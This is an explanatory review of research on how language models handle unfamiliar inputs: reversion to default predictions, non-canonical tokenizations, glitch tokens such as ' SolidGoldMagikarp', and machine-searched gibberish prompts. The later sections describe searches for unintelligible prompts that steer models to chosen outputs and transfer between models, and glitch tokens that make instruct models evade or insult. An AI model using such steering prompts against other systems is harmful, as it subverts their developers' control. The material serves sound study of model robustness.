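Here yᵢ is the right answer to example i and L is the loss. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, f* is the frequency of each label. If half the training photographs show cats, 30% show dogs and 20% show birds, the best blind guess is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For a network that predicts a number and minimizes the squared error, f* is the average of the training answers.

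The researchers trained networks on eight datasets, nearly all of them images, and tested them on unfamiliar versions such as noisy photographs, sketches of the same objects, and skin images from patients in another country. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training set. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could not tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it always could. As this score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the blind guess. The trend held for three loss functions and for both Transformers and convolutional networks, a common design for images.

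One of the loss functions makes a network predict a spread as well as a number. On unfamiliar inputs the predicted spread grew, as it would if the network were falling back on the best guess it could make without seeing the input. The networks' outputs were therefore not all just shrinking towards zero.

The evidence from text is weaker. It comes from a single set of Amazon reviews. To make the test reviews more unusual, the researchers kept only those the model had misclassified. Classifiers' predictions tend to be less confident on inputs they get wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the predictions towards the blind guess.

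### How the input loses its influence

Each layer of a network multiplies its input φ by a table of weights W and adds biases b, which are the same for every input. Training inputs produce values of φ that point mostly in a few directions, and W produces large outputs for those directions. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs point partly in other directions, so Wφ is smaller. This reduction builds up from layer to layer, so the biases determine more and more of the output.

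This would explain why the outputs become alike, but not why they approach the best blind guess. When the researchers set the input's contribution to zero at a late layer, so that only the remaining constants produced the output, the result was close to the blind guess. They also have a partial proof for a simplified classifier with two labels. The classifier's final bias depends only on the training examples nearest the boundary between the labels, and it approximates the blind guess if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

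The blind guess depends on the loss, so a developer can choose what a network falls back to. The researchers trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer to a ten-class image problem. The reward was 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Picking a class without seeing the image gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so declining is best. As the images got noisier, this network declined more often. An ordinary classifier almost never did, because declining was never the right label in its training data.

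### Exceptions

Kang and colleagues report two cases in which unfamiliar inputs did not push a model towards the blind guess. When they altered images of digits to fool a classifier, its predictions moved further from the blind guess, and the activity inside the network grew stronger instead of weaker. The second case involved a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the blind guess, but adding speckled noise made it predict higher ages. The researchers suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

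Some theorems also seem to contradict the hypothesis. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Hein and colleagues on ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. These networks compute functions made of linear pieces, and the outermost pieces extend forever. If one of two classes scores 2 points higher than the other, the gap can grow to about 20 points ten times as far out along the same piece, raising the classifier's confidence from 88% to practically 100%.

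These results concern inputs that move arbitrarily far from the training data, whereas the pixels of a noisy photograph stay within a fixed range, so both findings can be correct. Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's numbers to a standard size, also prevents the runaway growth. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves, for an idealized network trained to convergence, that one layer normalization step keeps the output bounded however far the input moves. Transformers use normalization throughout. A bounded output can still give high probability to a wrong answer, so the theorem doesn't imply a return to the blind guess.

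### The blind guess of a language model

A next-token predictor that had to give the same probabilities after every prompt would do best with the unigram distribution, which gives each token its overall frequency in the training text. This follows from the same calculation that showed the true conditional probabilities to be optimal, with all contexts pooled into one.

Language models learn this guess early in training. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that their predictions first approach the frequencies of single tokens, then those of token pairs, and only later become more nuanced. A trained model keeps some of this frequency information in its constants, which is consistent with the hypothesis. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that a bias term near GPT-2's output raises the probability of common words and lowers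 that of rare ones.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, looked for parts of the network that adjust this tendency from one prompt to the next. They studied a base model, Pythia 410M, because its training corpus is public and they could count the tokens. When the model was less certain, its output tended to be closer to the token frequencies in that corpus. To find the cause, they fixed individual neurons in the last layer at their average activity and measured how the output changed. They then repeated the test while preventing any change along the pattern that raises or lowers each token according to its frequency. For some neurons, much of the effect disappeared, so they had been acting through that pattern. The researchers call these token frequency neurons.

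One of these neurons brings the output closer to the token frequencies by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. The model must therefore have been predicting common tokens even more often than their frequency justified.

#### A single direction for token frequency

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, give a simpler description that covers these neurons too. The last step of a language model turns a list of numbers, y, into a score for each token. In models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia), the researchers found one direction, d, that by itself gives approximately the token frequencies. They then split y into a multiple of d and a remainder at right angles to it, y = λd + r. After the softmax, this becomes

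probability of a token ∝ (frequency of the token)^λ × (a factor that depends on the context)

Suppose one token is 1,000 times as common as another. The first term favours the more common token by a factor of 1,000 when λ is 1 and about 32 when λ is 0.5. When λ is 0, frequency has no effect.

The researchers measured λ on 200 passages from Wikipedia. It was high at the beginning of a passage and fell as the context grew. When they joined two unrelated articles, λ jumped at the join and fell again as the second article continued. When they shuffled the tokens of each passage, λ stayed high throughout, so a long prompt doesn't reduce it unless the model can get information from the text. In Llama-3.1-70B, λ fell below zero in long passages, which means the first term favoured rare tokens.

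This is the best evidence that language models revert to something like a blind guess. However, λ describes only one of the two terms, so even when λ is 1, the output matches the token frequencies only if the other term is the same for every token.

Hryszko (2026, *The Randomness Floor*) tested models on prompts with almost no content, including empty strings and nonsense syllables, and found that their outputs stayed far from a uniform choice among all tokens. This fits reversion to a default answer, since token frequencies are also far from uniform, but Hryszko did not compare the outputs with those frequencies. Each score also averages over about 500 generated tokens, so most predictions had the model's own earlier text as context.

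### Defining a word that isn't there

A model that fell back on token frequencies completely would write little besides commas, full stops and words like "the". Most strange prompts don't have this effect because the model can still make use of part of the prompt. If r is the part it can use and u is the part it cannot, the natural blind guess is an average over what u might have been:

P(x | r) = Σ P(u | r) × P(x | r, u)

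When r is empty, this gives the token frequencies. When r is most of a sentence, it can give something much more specific.

Matthew Watkins tested a case like this in *Mapping the semantic void*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2023. He gave the base model GPT-J the prompt "A typical definition of '…' would be '" and replaced the word being defined with an embedding that belongs to no token. GPT-J represents each token as an embedding of 4,096 numbers, and nearly all of these embeddings lie at a distance of about 1 from their mean. Watkins chose 100 random points at each of 112 distances from the mean.

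At the mean, GPT-J's definition was "a person who is not a member of a group". At a distance of 1 from the mean, the definitions were still mostly about groups and their members. Between about 2 and 200, small round objects, holes, and pieces of wood or metal became common, and the definitions were most varied at around 5 to 10. Beyond 500, nearly all the definitions again described a member of some group. Two other ways of asking for a definition gave similar results, except near the mean, where the typical answer was "to be" or "to have".

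Watkins (2024) extended the experiment to fifteen more open base models in *What’s up with all the non-Mormons?*, with 50 points at each distance. Group membership was the most common theme across the models. Eight of the sixteen used identical words to define at least one point as someone outside the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. But GPT-2 and the three largest Pythia models had no stock answer far from the mean, where they produced nonsense.

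#### Is normalization to blame?

Several readers suggested that layer normalization makes the definitions vague at very small and very large distances. Points near the mean differ from it only slightly, so they all look much alike after rescaling. Very far from the mean, the cause may be that a Transformer adds each layer's results to the original embedding. If the embedding is hundreds of times its usual size, those additions hardly change it, and later layers get little information from earlier ones.

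Results with real words fit this account. In *Mapping the semantic void II*, Watkins moved the embedding of " broccoli" along a straight line towards the mean and away from it. GPT-J still defined it as a vegetable at distances from about 0.53 to 145 from the mean, and returned to people and groups only outside that range. So an embedding's direction from the mean seems to carry most of its meaning, and its distance seems to matter only at the extremes. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction of any given word, so a random point resembles no real word even at a normal distance from the mean.

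But normalization of unusual embeddings can't be the whole explanation, because Watkins also got the stock answers from ordinary tokens. When he left nothing between the quotation marks for the model to define, GPT-J again described a member of a group, and two Pythia models again described someone outside the Latter-day Saints. GPT-4's base model answered several versions of the prompt with "a person who is not a member of the clergy". GPT-3 also gave such definitions for some anomalous tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp". Normalization may explain why a strange embedding gives the model no usable information, but it doesn't explain what the model does without that information.

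The formula above suggests that, with no word to define, the best guess is a typical dictionary definition. Many of those describe a kind of person. One commenter proposed that the model keeps its first, generic guess because it gets no information from the place where the word should be. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) provides some independent support for this idea, finding that the early layers of language models favour very common tokens and that later layers replace them with ones that suit the context.

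The odd details may come from how the program picks tokens. Another commenter pointed out that always taking a very probable next token can produce a long phrase that is rare as a whole. "Church" is a likely word after "a member of the", and few churches have names that begin "Church of". When Watkins gave GPT-4's base model a definition that stopped at "Church", over 30% of its continuations named the Latter-day Saints and nearly all the others named the Church of England.

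#### How far to trust the samples

Watkins chose his examples by eye. The second post presents the "most salient findings", with links to the complete outputs. For the bar charts in the first post, he read through the definitions before listing the keywords to count. Anyone who reads thousands of short definitions will notice some themes, and he did not check how often these themes appear in real dictionaries. The evidence for a few stock answers is therefore stronger than the evidence for particular themes such as holes or small round things.

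Identical long sentences from different models are harder to explain by selection alone. But several of the models learned from overlapping web text, which may be why they share a default. When a reader gave the empty-string prompt to cosmo-1b, a model trained mostly on synthetic text, it answered "the set of all functions from X to Y".

### When the default looks like a specific answer

People sometimes ask language models about things that don't exist. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) gave models the beginnings of lists such as "The following 25 manga were drawn by Haru Tanemura", an invented artist. None of the Pythia base models declined to answer. Those with fewer than a billion parameters mostly repeated themselves, and about 15% of their answers were made-up facts, compared with over 30% for the larger models.

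An invented title can come from a cautious default, even though it looks like the opposite. The model can use everything in this prompt except the name, so it spreads probability over many plausible manga titles. Suppose a thousand titles have a probability of 0.1% each. The program still has to pick one, and the reader sees no sign of the other 999. Larger models have learned more titles, which may be why they invent more and repeat less. Sampling tokens instead of always taking the most probable one also reduced repetition and increased invention.

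Post-training can replace this default with another. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned the base model Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second model, trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, increasingly gave that response instead. A third model was trained on "I don't know" equally often, but not specifically for unfamiliar questions, and it did not give that response more often on unfamiliar test questions. A fine-tuned model's default answer thus depends on the answers it was trained to give to unfamiliar questions.

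Other specific errors occur when a novel input strongly activates something the network has learned, as the speckled faces did with wrinkles, and these errors are not defaults. The full-trace model that Yang and colleagues trained made the same kind of error with the planted values, because it could still use the shortcut. A network is most likely to revert to a default when the input contains little that it has learned to use. A prompt such as "abaa" or a chessboard with three queens consists entirely of familiar pieces that the network can use, so its answer depends on which rule it has learned for them.

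## What does a model make of token sequences that no text produces?

A prompt can also combine familiar tokens in a sequence that no text would produce. Many models have a single token for " cat", including the space before the word, as well as tokens for " c" and "at", which help to spell other words. The tokenizer always turns "cat" into the single token, so the word never appears in training as " c" followed by "at". A researcher can bypass the tokenizer and give the model those two tokens anyway. Unlike a cipher, this doesn't change any characters in the text.

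### One word, many cuts

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which splits a text into bytes (one for each English letter) and then joins neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of merges. The same text therefore always gives the same tokens, called its canonical tokenization. The split can look arbitrary. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", although its vocabulary also contains "Th" and "ing" (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, 2025).

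The word " cat" could also be split into a space plus "cat", a space plus "c" and "at", or four single characters. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text, and "Hello, world" already has hundreds. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) puts the average number of splits for a set of Bengali sentences at about 10^64 with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3.

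Vieira and colleagues point out that non-canonical sequences never occur in the training data, however large the corpus. Such a prompt therefore has a probability of exactly zero, even for a model trained on web text. (A few developers make exceptions. DeepSeek, for example, randomly split some punctuation tokens while training its V3 model.)

The softmax still gives some probability to non-canonical sequences, which the tokenizer never produces from text. Vieira and colleagues prove that forbidding them lowers a model's loss by −log₂ Z bits per document, where Z is the probability that a document written by the model is canonical. For the base model Llama-3.1-8B, the loss fell by about 1.4 bits per document. That implies a Z of about 0.38, so more than half of the documents the model writes would contain at least one non-canonical split. These splits are still rare per token, because one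 is enough to make a whole document non-canonical.

Splitting the same text into different tokens makes an unusually clean test because the right answer doesn't change. A question about cats has the same answer however the word "cat" is split, whereas nobody can say what the right continuation of "abaa" is.

### What post-trained models keep

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three post-trained models on 20 standard benchmarks with the prompts tokenized in unfamiliar ways. One version split each token at random into smaller tokens from the vocabulary, and the other split the whole prompt into single characters. The table shows how much of its usual score each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

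| Model | Random cuts | Single characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models that did best on ordinary prompts also kept the largest share of their scores. Scores generally fell further as the pieces got smaller.

These percentages make the weaker results look better than they are, because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. On easy science questions, OLMo-2's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when the prompt was split into single characters. It kept 43% of its original score, but guessing among four options would give 25% accuracy, so it lost most of its advantage over guessing. Qwen-2.5's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 90.8%.

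All three models kept slightly more of their scores on average when they wrote out an answer than when they had to name an option immediately. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the written answers, which were in canonical tokens, gave the models some familiar context to continue from.

#### When the unfamiliar cut is better

Some unfamiliar tokenizations improved the results. Llama-3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, giving "1", "000" and "000". The post-trained model's accuracy on addition and subtraction with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

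When digits are grouped from the right, the last token always holds the hundreds, tens and units, and the one before it holds the thousands, whereas in groups from the left, a token's place value depends on how many digits follow it. Ordinary text also contains many numbers with commas, such as 8,492,079,913, which group digits from the right. Grouping from the right may therefore have been closer to something useful in the training data than the canonical grouping from the left was.

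Splitting text into characters also helped Llama-3.1 with tasks that depend on spelling. Its accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters, from 49.7% to 57.4% at inventing phrases to fit an acronym, and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code. A token sequence with zero probability in training can thus lead to better answers than the canonical tokenization of the same prompt.

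### Base models continue the "misspellings"

The base versions of OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 reacted very differently when Zheng and colleagues gave them instructions cut into single characters, with the labels "Question" and "Answer". Even in the better case, fewer than a third of the words in the output were on a list of 10,000 common English words. When a user who liked having guests asked for a recipe, one base model's reply was misspelled but still mentioned the guests, with the words "you enjoy haviin gauests at your hoome".

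Zheng and colleagues explain this by proposing that a base model recovers the meaning of the oddly cut words but treats them as misspelled, and then continues the text in the same style. This is reasonable behaviour for a predictor of web text, where a badly spelled paragraph is usually followed by another.

Two tests on Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 common words, examined the two parts of this explanation. In the first, the model received a word split into single-character tokens and had to repeat it, correcting any typing errors. The base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the post-trained model 92.0%. In the second, the model saw a correctly spelled word split into single-character tokens beside a real misspelling in canonical tokens, and had to pick the misspelling. The base model scored 48.2% and the post-trained model 55.8%, while guessing would score 50%.

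The first result is good evidence that the base model recognizes the words. The second is weaker evidence, because a model that could not spot misspellings at all would also score about 50%. But a model could plausibly confuse a correctly spelled word split into small pieces with a misspelling. Common words usually have their own tokens, so in training text they appear in small pieces mainly when someone has misspelled them. "Hoome", for example, is split up because it probably has no token of its own.

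#### What fine-tuning changes

The OLMo-2 and Tülu 3 model families have public versions from each stage of training. Much of the improvement in fluency came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage that trains a base model on instructions paired with good responses. To find out why, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, several times, changing one thing each time. They gave each version prompts split into single characters. Each version's score is the share of its output words that appear on the list of common words.

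| Change to the fine-tuning | Result |
| --- | --- |
| None | Fluent (0.79) |
| The loss also covers the words of the instruction | Still fluent |
| Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels replace the chat markers | Still fluent |
| Nothing marks where the instruction ends and the response begins | Incoherent (0.07) |
| Each response is split in two, and the halves take the places of instruction and response | Incoherent (0.18) |

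The second row rules out the idea that the model became fluent because its loss excluded the instructions. The last row is the most informative. This version was trained with the chat markers and the same fluent responses, but the text after the marker always continued the text before it. A model can predict such data well by continuing in the same style, so it produces more misspellings when the first half looks misspelled. Real instructions and their responses serve different purposes and usually differ in style, so copying the instruction's style is a poor way to predict the response.

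The labels alone are not enough either. The base models had "Question" and "Answer" in their prompts and still wrote nonsense, so fine-tuning had to teach the model what follows those labels.

The instructions in the fine-tuning data were all tokenized canonically, so the data did not show how to respond to instructions tokenized in other ways. The rules "write fluently after the marker" and "write fluently unless the instruction looks misspelled" could fit the examples about equally well. The first rule requires no test of the instruction's spelling, just as GPT-4.1's broad 19th-century persona required no test of whether a question was about birds.

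#### Base models that only have to choose

If base models understand oddly cut text, they should do well when they only have to read it. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*. They gave it ten solved examples in canonical tokens, followed by a question cut into tokens at random, and compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 to 7.4 percentage points on six tests of general knowledge and common sense.

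The post-trained Llama-3.1-8B in Zheng and colleagues' study lost more than this on all five benchmarks that the two studies share. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison, in particular because Steger and colleagues left the answer options in canonical tokens. But the results give no reason to think that the understanding itself comes from post-training.

The base model lost more, 13.6 points, on questions about the letters in words, such as which word ends in "o". Most of this loss disappeared when Steger and colleagues also split the text of the prompt's ten examples into random pieces. The model could evidently learn from those examples how to handle the unfamiliar pieces.

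Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model robust to noncanonical tokens. After Steger and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on letter questions with canonical tokens, it answered 94.0% of new ones correctly, but its accuracy fell by 29.8 points when they split the questions into tokens at random. Fine-tuning on randomly split versions of the training questions nearly eliminated the drop without lowering accuracy on canonical tokens.

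### The same test in other languages

Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the experiment in 27 languages with three post-trained models and six sets of questions. Averaged over languages and tasks, splitting the text into tokens at random lowered the scores of Llama-3.1-8B by 23.8%, Qwen3-8B by 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B by 9.9%. Splitting it into single characters lowered them by 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%. Scores in English were among the most stable, while those in Basque and Hungarian were among those that fell most, so testing only in English overstates how robust models are.

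Ghosh and Jyothi link these differences to how many pieces the tokenizer normally splits each language's words into. Tokenizers learn their merges mostly from text in a few major languages, and they often split words in other languages into several pieces. The model's accuracy tended to fall more in languages with more pieces per word. Within English, too, the model was more likely to fail on questions whose words were normally split into more pieces.

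This pattern reverses at the extreme. Qwen3's tokenizer already splits Bengali almost into single characters, so a new split can't change much. Splitting the text fully into characters lowered its accuracy on science questions only from 57.7% to 53.0%. Gemma's tokenizer uses larger pieces for Bengali, and Gemma's accuracy on the same Bengali questions fell from 65.6% to 47.0%. The models differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that the damage depends on how far the new split is from the one the model learned.

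Longer sequences might be harder to process whatever tokens they contain, so Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one test using only cuts that gave almost the same number of tokens as the canonical one. They report that the gap "largely persists", which somewhat overstates their results. For sequences up to 5% longer than canonical, the average drop is about 3 points, compared with about 7 or more for unrestricted cuts. Where the cuts fall does matter on its own, but much of the damage seems to come from greater length or the larger number of changed pieces that accompanies it.

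The script also seems to matter. Another test used each model's internal representation of a sentence to find its translation in another language. Splitting the text into different tokens generally hurt performance less in Chinese, Japanese and Korean than in European languages written in the Latin alphabet, and hurt it most in Thai. Larger models were somewhat more robust. On one set of reading questions, the average drop in performance was 14.6% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 10.8% for one with 14 billion.

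### Gibberish with a predictable effect

A sentence split into unusual tokens still reads normally. Researchers have also used automatic searches to find prompts that read as nonsense but reliably lead a model to a particular output. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) found that many ordinary prompts have an unintelligible counterpart with a similar effect, and that these counterparts often work on other models too. One counterpart, which contains the fragments "Produ", "bundcules" and "of stars efect", makes several models more likely to explain how stars form than a normal question does.

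Models give these prompts a tiny but nonzero probability. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) measured this in two base models from Meta's OPT family, using perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token). For the larger model, OPT-1.3b, the average perplexity was about 400 for prompts written by people and 30,000 for machine-generated ones. Giving every token in the vocabulary equal probability would produce a perplexity of 50,265, so the model predicted the machine-generated prompts only slightly better than uniform guessing would.

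Machine-generated gibberish worked better than human-written prompts at getting OPT-1.3b to complete facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. The model was right 46.1% of the time after the machine-generated prompts and 28.8% after the human ones. But the search had selected its prompts for their accuracy on similar facts, while people had written theirs to be clear, so the result doesn't mean that gibberish suits the model better in general.

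#### Inside the network

Kervadec and colleagues also compared which neurons the prompts activated. Different human prompts for the same task activated many of the same neurons, and so did different machine-generated prompts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap within each kind was between 33 and 66. The overlap between human and machine-generated prompts was only 13 to 26, even though both led to answers about the same facts.

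They then looked for neurons that were typical of each kind of prompt. Neurons typical of human prompts responded mostly to ordinary words, including many verbs and function words. Neurons typical of machine-generated prompts responded more to code fragments, punctuation and unusual symbols, although in the larger model they also responded to many ordinary words. The researchers tentatively conclude that the models have a separate pathway for unnatural input. The neuron profiles are weak evidence, because only four neurons in each model met the criteria for machine-generated prompts made of real tokens.

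The effect depends on training. When the researchers ran the same search on networks with random weights, the resulting prompts almost never produced a correct answer.

#### Which tokens matter

*Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec et al., 2024) analyzes such prompts token by token. The paper covers five base models and one post-trained model, but most of its results are for the base model Pythia-6.9B. Each of the 208 machine-generated, ten-token prompts for that model led to exactly the same continuation as a passage from Wikipedia did.

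One of these prompts contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" among meaningless fragments and ended with "they". The model continued with "attack the body's own tissues". People can make sense of this once they see which tokens matter, and the study found similar patterns across the whole set:

- The last token was almost always essential, and it usually led naturally into the continuation. Most neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occur together in Pythia's training corpus. But the last token of a prompt and the first token of its continuation occur together about as often as neighbouring tokens in normal text.
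- About 20% of the tokens had no effect on the continuation, and the researchers could delete them. They were probably there only because the search used a fixed length of ten.
- Some of the remaining tokens acted as keywords. Only a few other tokens could replace them, and these were often related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".
- Others acted as fillers. Many unrelated tokens could take their place, but deleting them changed the continuation.

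Changing a keyword sometimes changed the output in a sensible way. When the researchers replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one prompt, the output changed from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. Token order also mattered. Shuffling the tokens nearly always destroyed the continuation, even when the last token stayed in place.

Normal prompts had some of the same properties. On average, Rakotonirina and colleagues could remove 61% of the tokens from the original Wikipedia passages without changing what Pythia wrote next, and the last token was again by far the most important. They conclude that the machine-generated prompts exploit the way models process all text. This seems to conflict with the separate pathway that Kervadec and colleagues proposed, but the two studies measured different things in different models. Unusual tokens could activate unusual neurons while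 the model still relies mostly on the last token and a few keywords.

### How close is the nearest familiar reading?

A model may treat a strange input as the most similar normal text and continue from there. This fits how base models handled words split into tokens in unusual ways. They recovered the words, but continued the sentence as if it were badly spelled, because that was the most similar text in their training data. A model can therefore interpret a strange input as familiar text with the same meaning and still produce useless output.

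Machine-generated gibberish fits the idea less well. If the model turned it into the corresponding normal question, we would expect the two prompts to activate more of the same neurons than they do. The results look more like a partial match, in which the last token determines how the next phrase begins and the keywords determine its subject.

A partial match may be enough for simple questions but not for harder ones. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a search to turn short passages into noisy versions from which models could still recover the original. In one, the words and numbers of a problem about starfish appear out of order among scraps of code. The researchers then asked normal questions about the passages. The table gives the average accuracy of five post-trained models that were not used in the search.

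| Version of the passage | Facts about invented things | Simple maths problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Words shuffled, symbols added | 54% | 27% |
| Found by the search | 80% | 54% |

A model may only need to find the right word in the noise to answer a factual question. Maths problems also depend on which number belongs to which object, and accuracy on them dropped much further. Two base models, given eight solved examples in the prompt, did even worse on the maths problems. Llama-3-8B fell from 87% to 42% and Mistral-7B from 71% to 38%. Duan and colleagues conclude that models filter out the noise and infer the meaning from the remaining words. But accuracy was much lower on shuffled passages with the same words, so the arrangement that the search found must also have helped.

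Zheng and colleagues chose their cuts at random, so their results show what usually happens when someone cuts a normal text differently. A search, by contrast, keeps only the rare sequences that have the desired effect, so its results are weak evidence of how a model responds to gibberish in general.

The effect of such a prompt is also easier to explain than to predict. Rakotonirina and colleagues marked by hand which tokens in the machine-generated prompts seemed important. The tokens they marked had a median of only 2 possible replacements, compared with 15 for the rest, so their judgements were fairly good. But they could see the model's continuation while marking them.

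## What happens when a token was almost never seen in training?

A model's vocabulary can contain tokens that occurred rarely or never in its training text. Researchers call these under-trained tokens. If a token triggers strange behaviour in a model, they call it an anomalous token or glitch token. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with a space in front.

### How the tokens turned up

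Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe how they came across a few strange tokens by accident. While developing a way to search for prompts that lead a model to a chosen output, they sorted the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J into clusters. Most clusters made sense, because tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. But when they looked up the token nearest each cluster's centre to see what the cluster was about, the same few strange tokens kept appearing, such as " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". In GPT-J, these were the tokens closest to the mean of all the embeddings.

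Web searches explained little, so they asked ChatGPT, which repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". They then asked a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, davinci-instruct-beta, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. After a second round with ChatGPT, 374 problem tokens remained. They called 241 of these "merely confused". Many were pieces of words, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT repeated as "sovereignty". The other 133 were "truly weird", and the two post-trained models reacted to them in several ways:

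- **Substitution.** ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as " reception". With most of the weird tokens it stopped after the opening quotation mark.
- **Evasion.** The GPT-3 model gave answers such as "I can't hear you" and "I can't do that".
- **Insults.** When they asked the GPT-3 model to repeat "StreamerBot", it answered "You're a jerk."
- **Varying answers at temperature 0.** At this setting the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. For " guiActiveUn", the GPT-3 model answered "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often.

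Rumbelow and Watkins suspect that rounding errors cause the varying answers. If two tokens have almost the same probability, a tiny difference in the arithmetic between runs can change which one ranks higher.

### What base models do with them

A base model won't necessarily follow an instruction to repeat a string. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins therefore prompted three base models with three examples of repeated strings, followed by a new string. They used 85 anomalous tokens, 100 English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

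| Model | Anomalous tokens repeated | English words | Nonsense strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

So the failure to repeat these tokens does not depend on post-training. The evidence for evasion in base models is weaker. When Rumbelow and Watkins made the request directly, the models often wrote apologies, and GPT-2 XL sometimes wrote that it was the most powerful being in the world. But a base model might continue any such request this way, and Rumbelow and Watkins did not report what the models wrote for ordinary tokens. All their examples of insults come from the GPT-3 instruct model.

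Substitution can begin in the base model. *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* compares the probabilities that several OpenAI models gave to the next token after a request to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". The base model code-davinci-002 gave 32% to "dis", which begins "disperse", and 33% to "dist", which begins "distribute". Of the two instruct models OpenAI trained from it, one gave "dis" 99.99% and the other gave "dist" 99.84%. Four other base models gave each of these tokens less than 0.1%. The wrong words therefore came from pretraining, and post-training made each instruct model strongly favor one of them. The same method found no matching base model for davinci-instruct-beta, so the origin of the insults remains unclear.

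*Anomalous tokens might disproportionately affect complex language tasks* (2023), a student project on GPT-2 small, claimed that anomalous tokens reduce accuracy more on harder tasks. When the prompt repeated a sequence several times, the model continued it about 90% of the time with both ordinary and anomalous tokens. When the prompt asked in words for a repetition, accuracy was 34% for ordinary tokens and 16% for anomalous ones. The author later found that the code for the easier task had used ordinary tokens in both conditions. In a rerun, the difference between the tasks disappeared, and the author withdrew the claim. Much of the early evidence on anomalous tokens comes from similarly quick tests, where such errors are easy to miss.

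### Two bodies of text

The usual explanation starts from the fact that developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, often on different text.

1. The tokenizer's merge list comes from a sample of text, and any string that is frequent enough there can become a token. On the Reddit forum r/counting, people take turns posting the next number. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, traces that token to a probable source, a member with 163,477 posts there.
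2. The developers then train the model on another collection, or on a more strictly filtered one. Posts that contain only a number are an obvious thing to filter out. The usernames go with them, but their tokens stay in the vocabulary.
3. The embedding table has one row of numbers for each token, and the prediction errors change an input row only when its token occurs in the input. A token that never occurs keeps the random numbers it started with, apart from the effect of any weight decay. If weight decay multiplies a row by 0.99999 at each of 500,000 training steps, the row shrinks to 0.7% of its original length but still points in the same direction.
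4. When a user types the string, the program looks up this row, and the later layers receive numbers that training never fitted them to use.

The output side works differently. To score token t, the model multiplies its final list of numbers, y, by an output vector for that token, u, and adds up the results. Let q be the probability that the model gives to t. The slope of the loss with respect to u is

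(q − 1) × y if t is the next token, and q × y if it is not

Training moves u slightly against this slope. If t never comes next in the training text, u moves away from y at every position, until t's score is so low that the model almost never writes it. The model therefore gets a lot of practice at not writing an unused token, though it gets none at reading it.

Some models, such as GPT-2, have tied weights, meaning they use one table for both input and output. In these models, training updates on the output side also move a rare token's input embedding away from its starting point. GPT-J has two separate tables, so its unused input embeddings stay near where they began or shrink.

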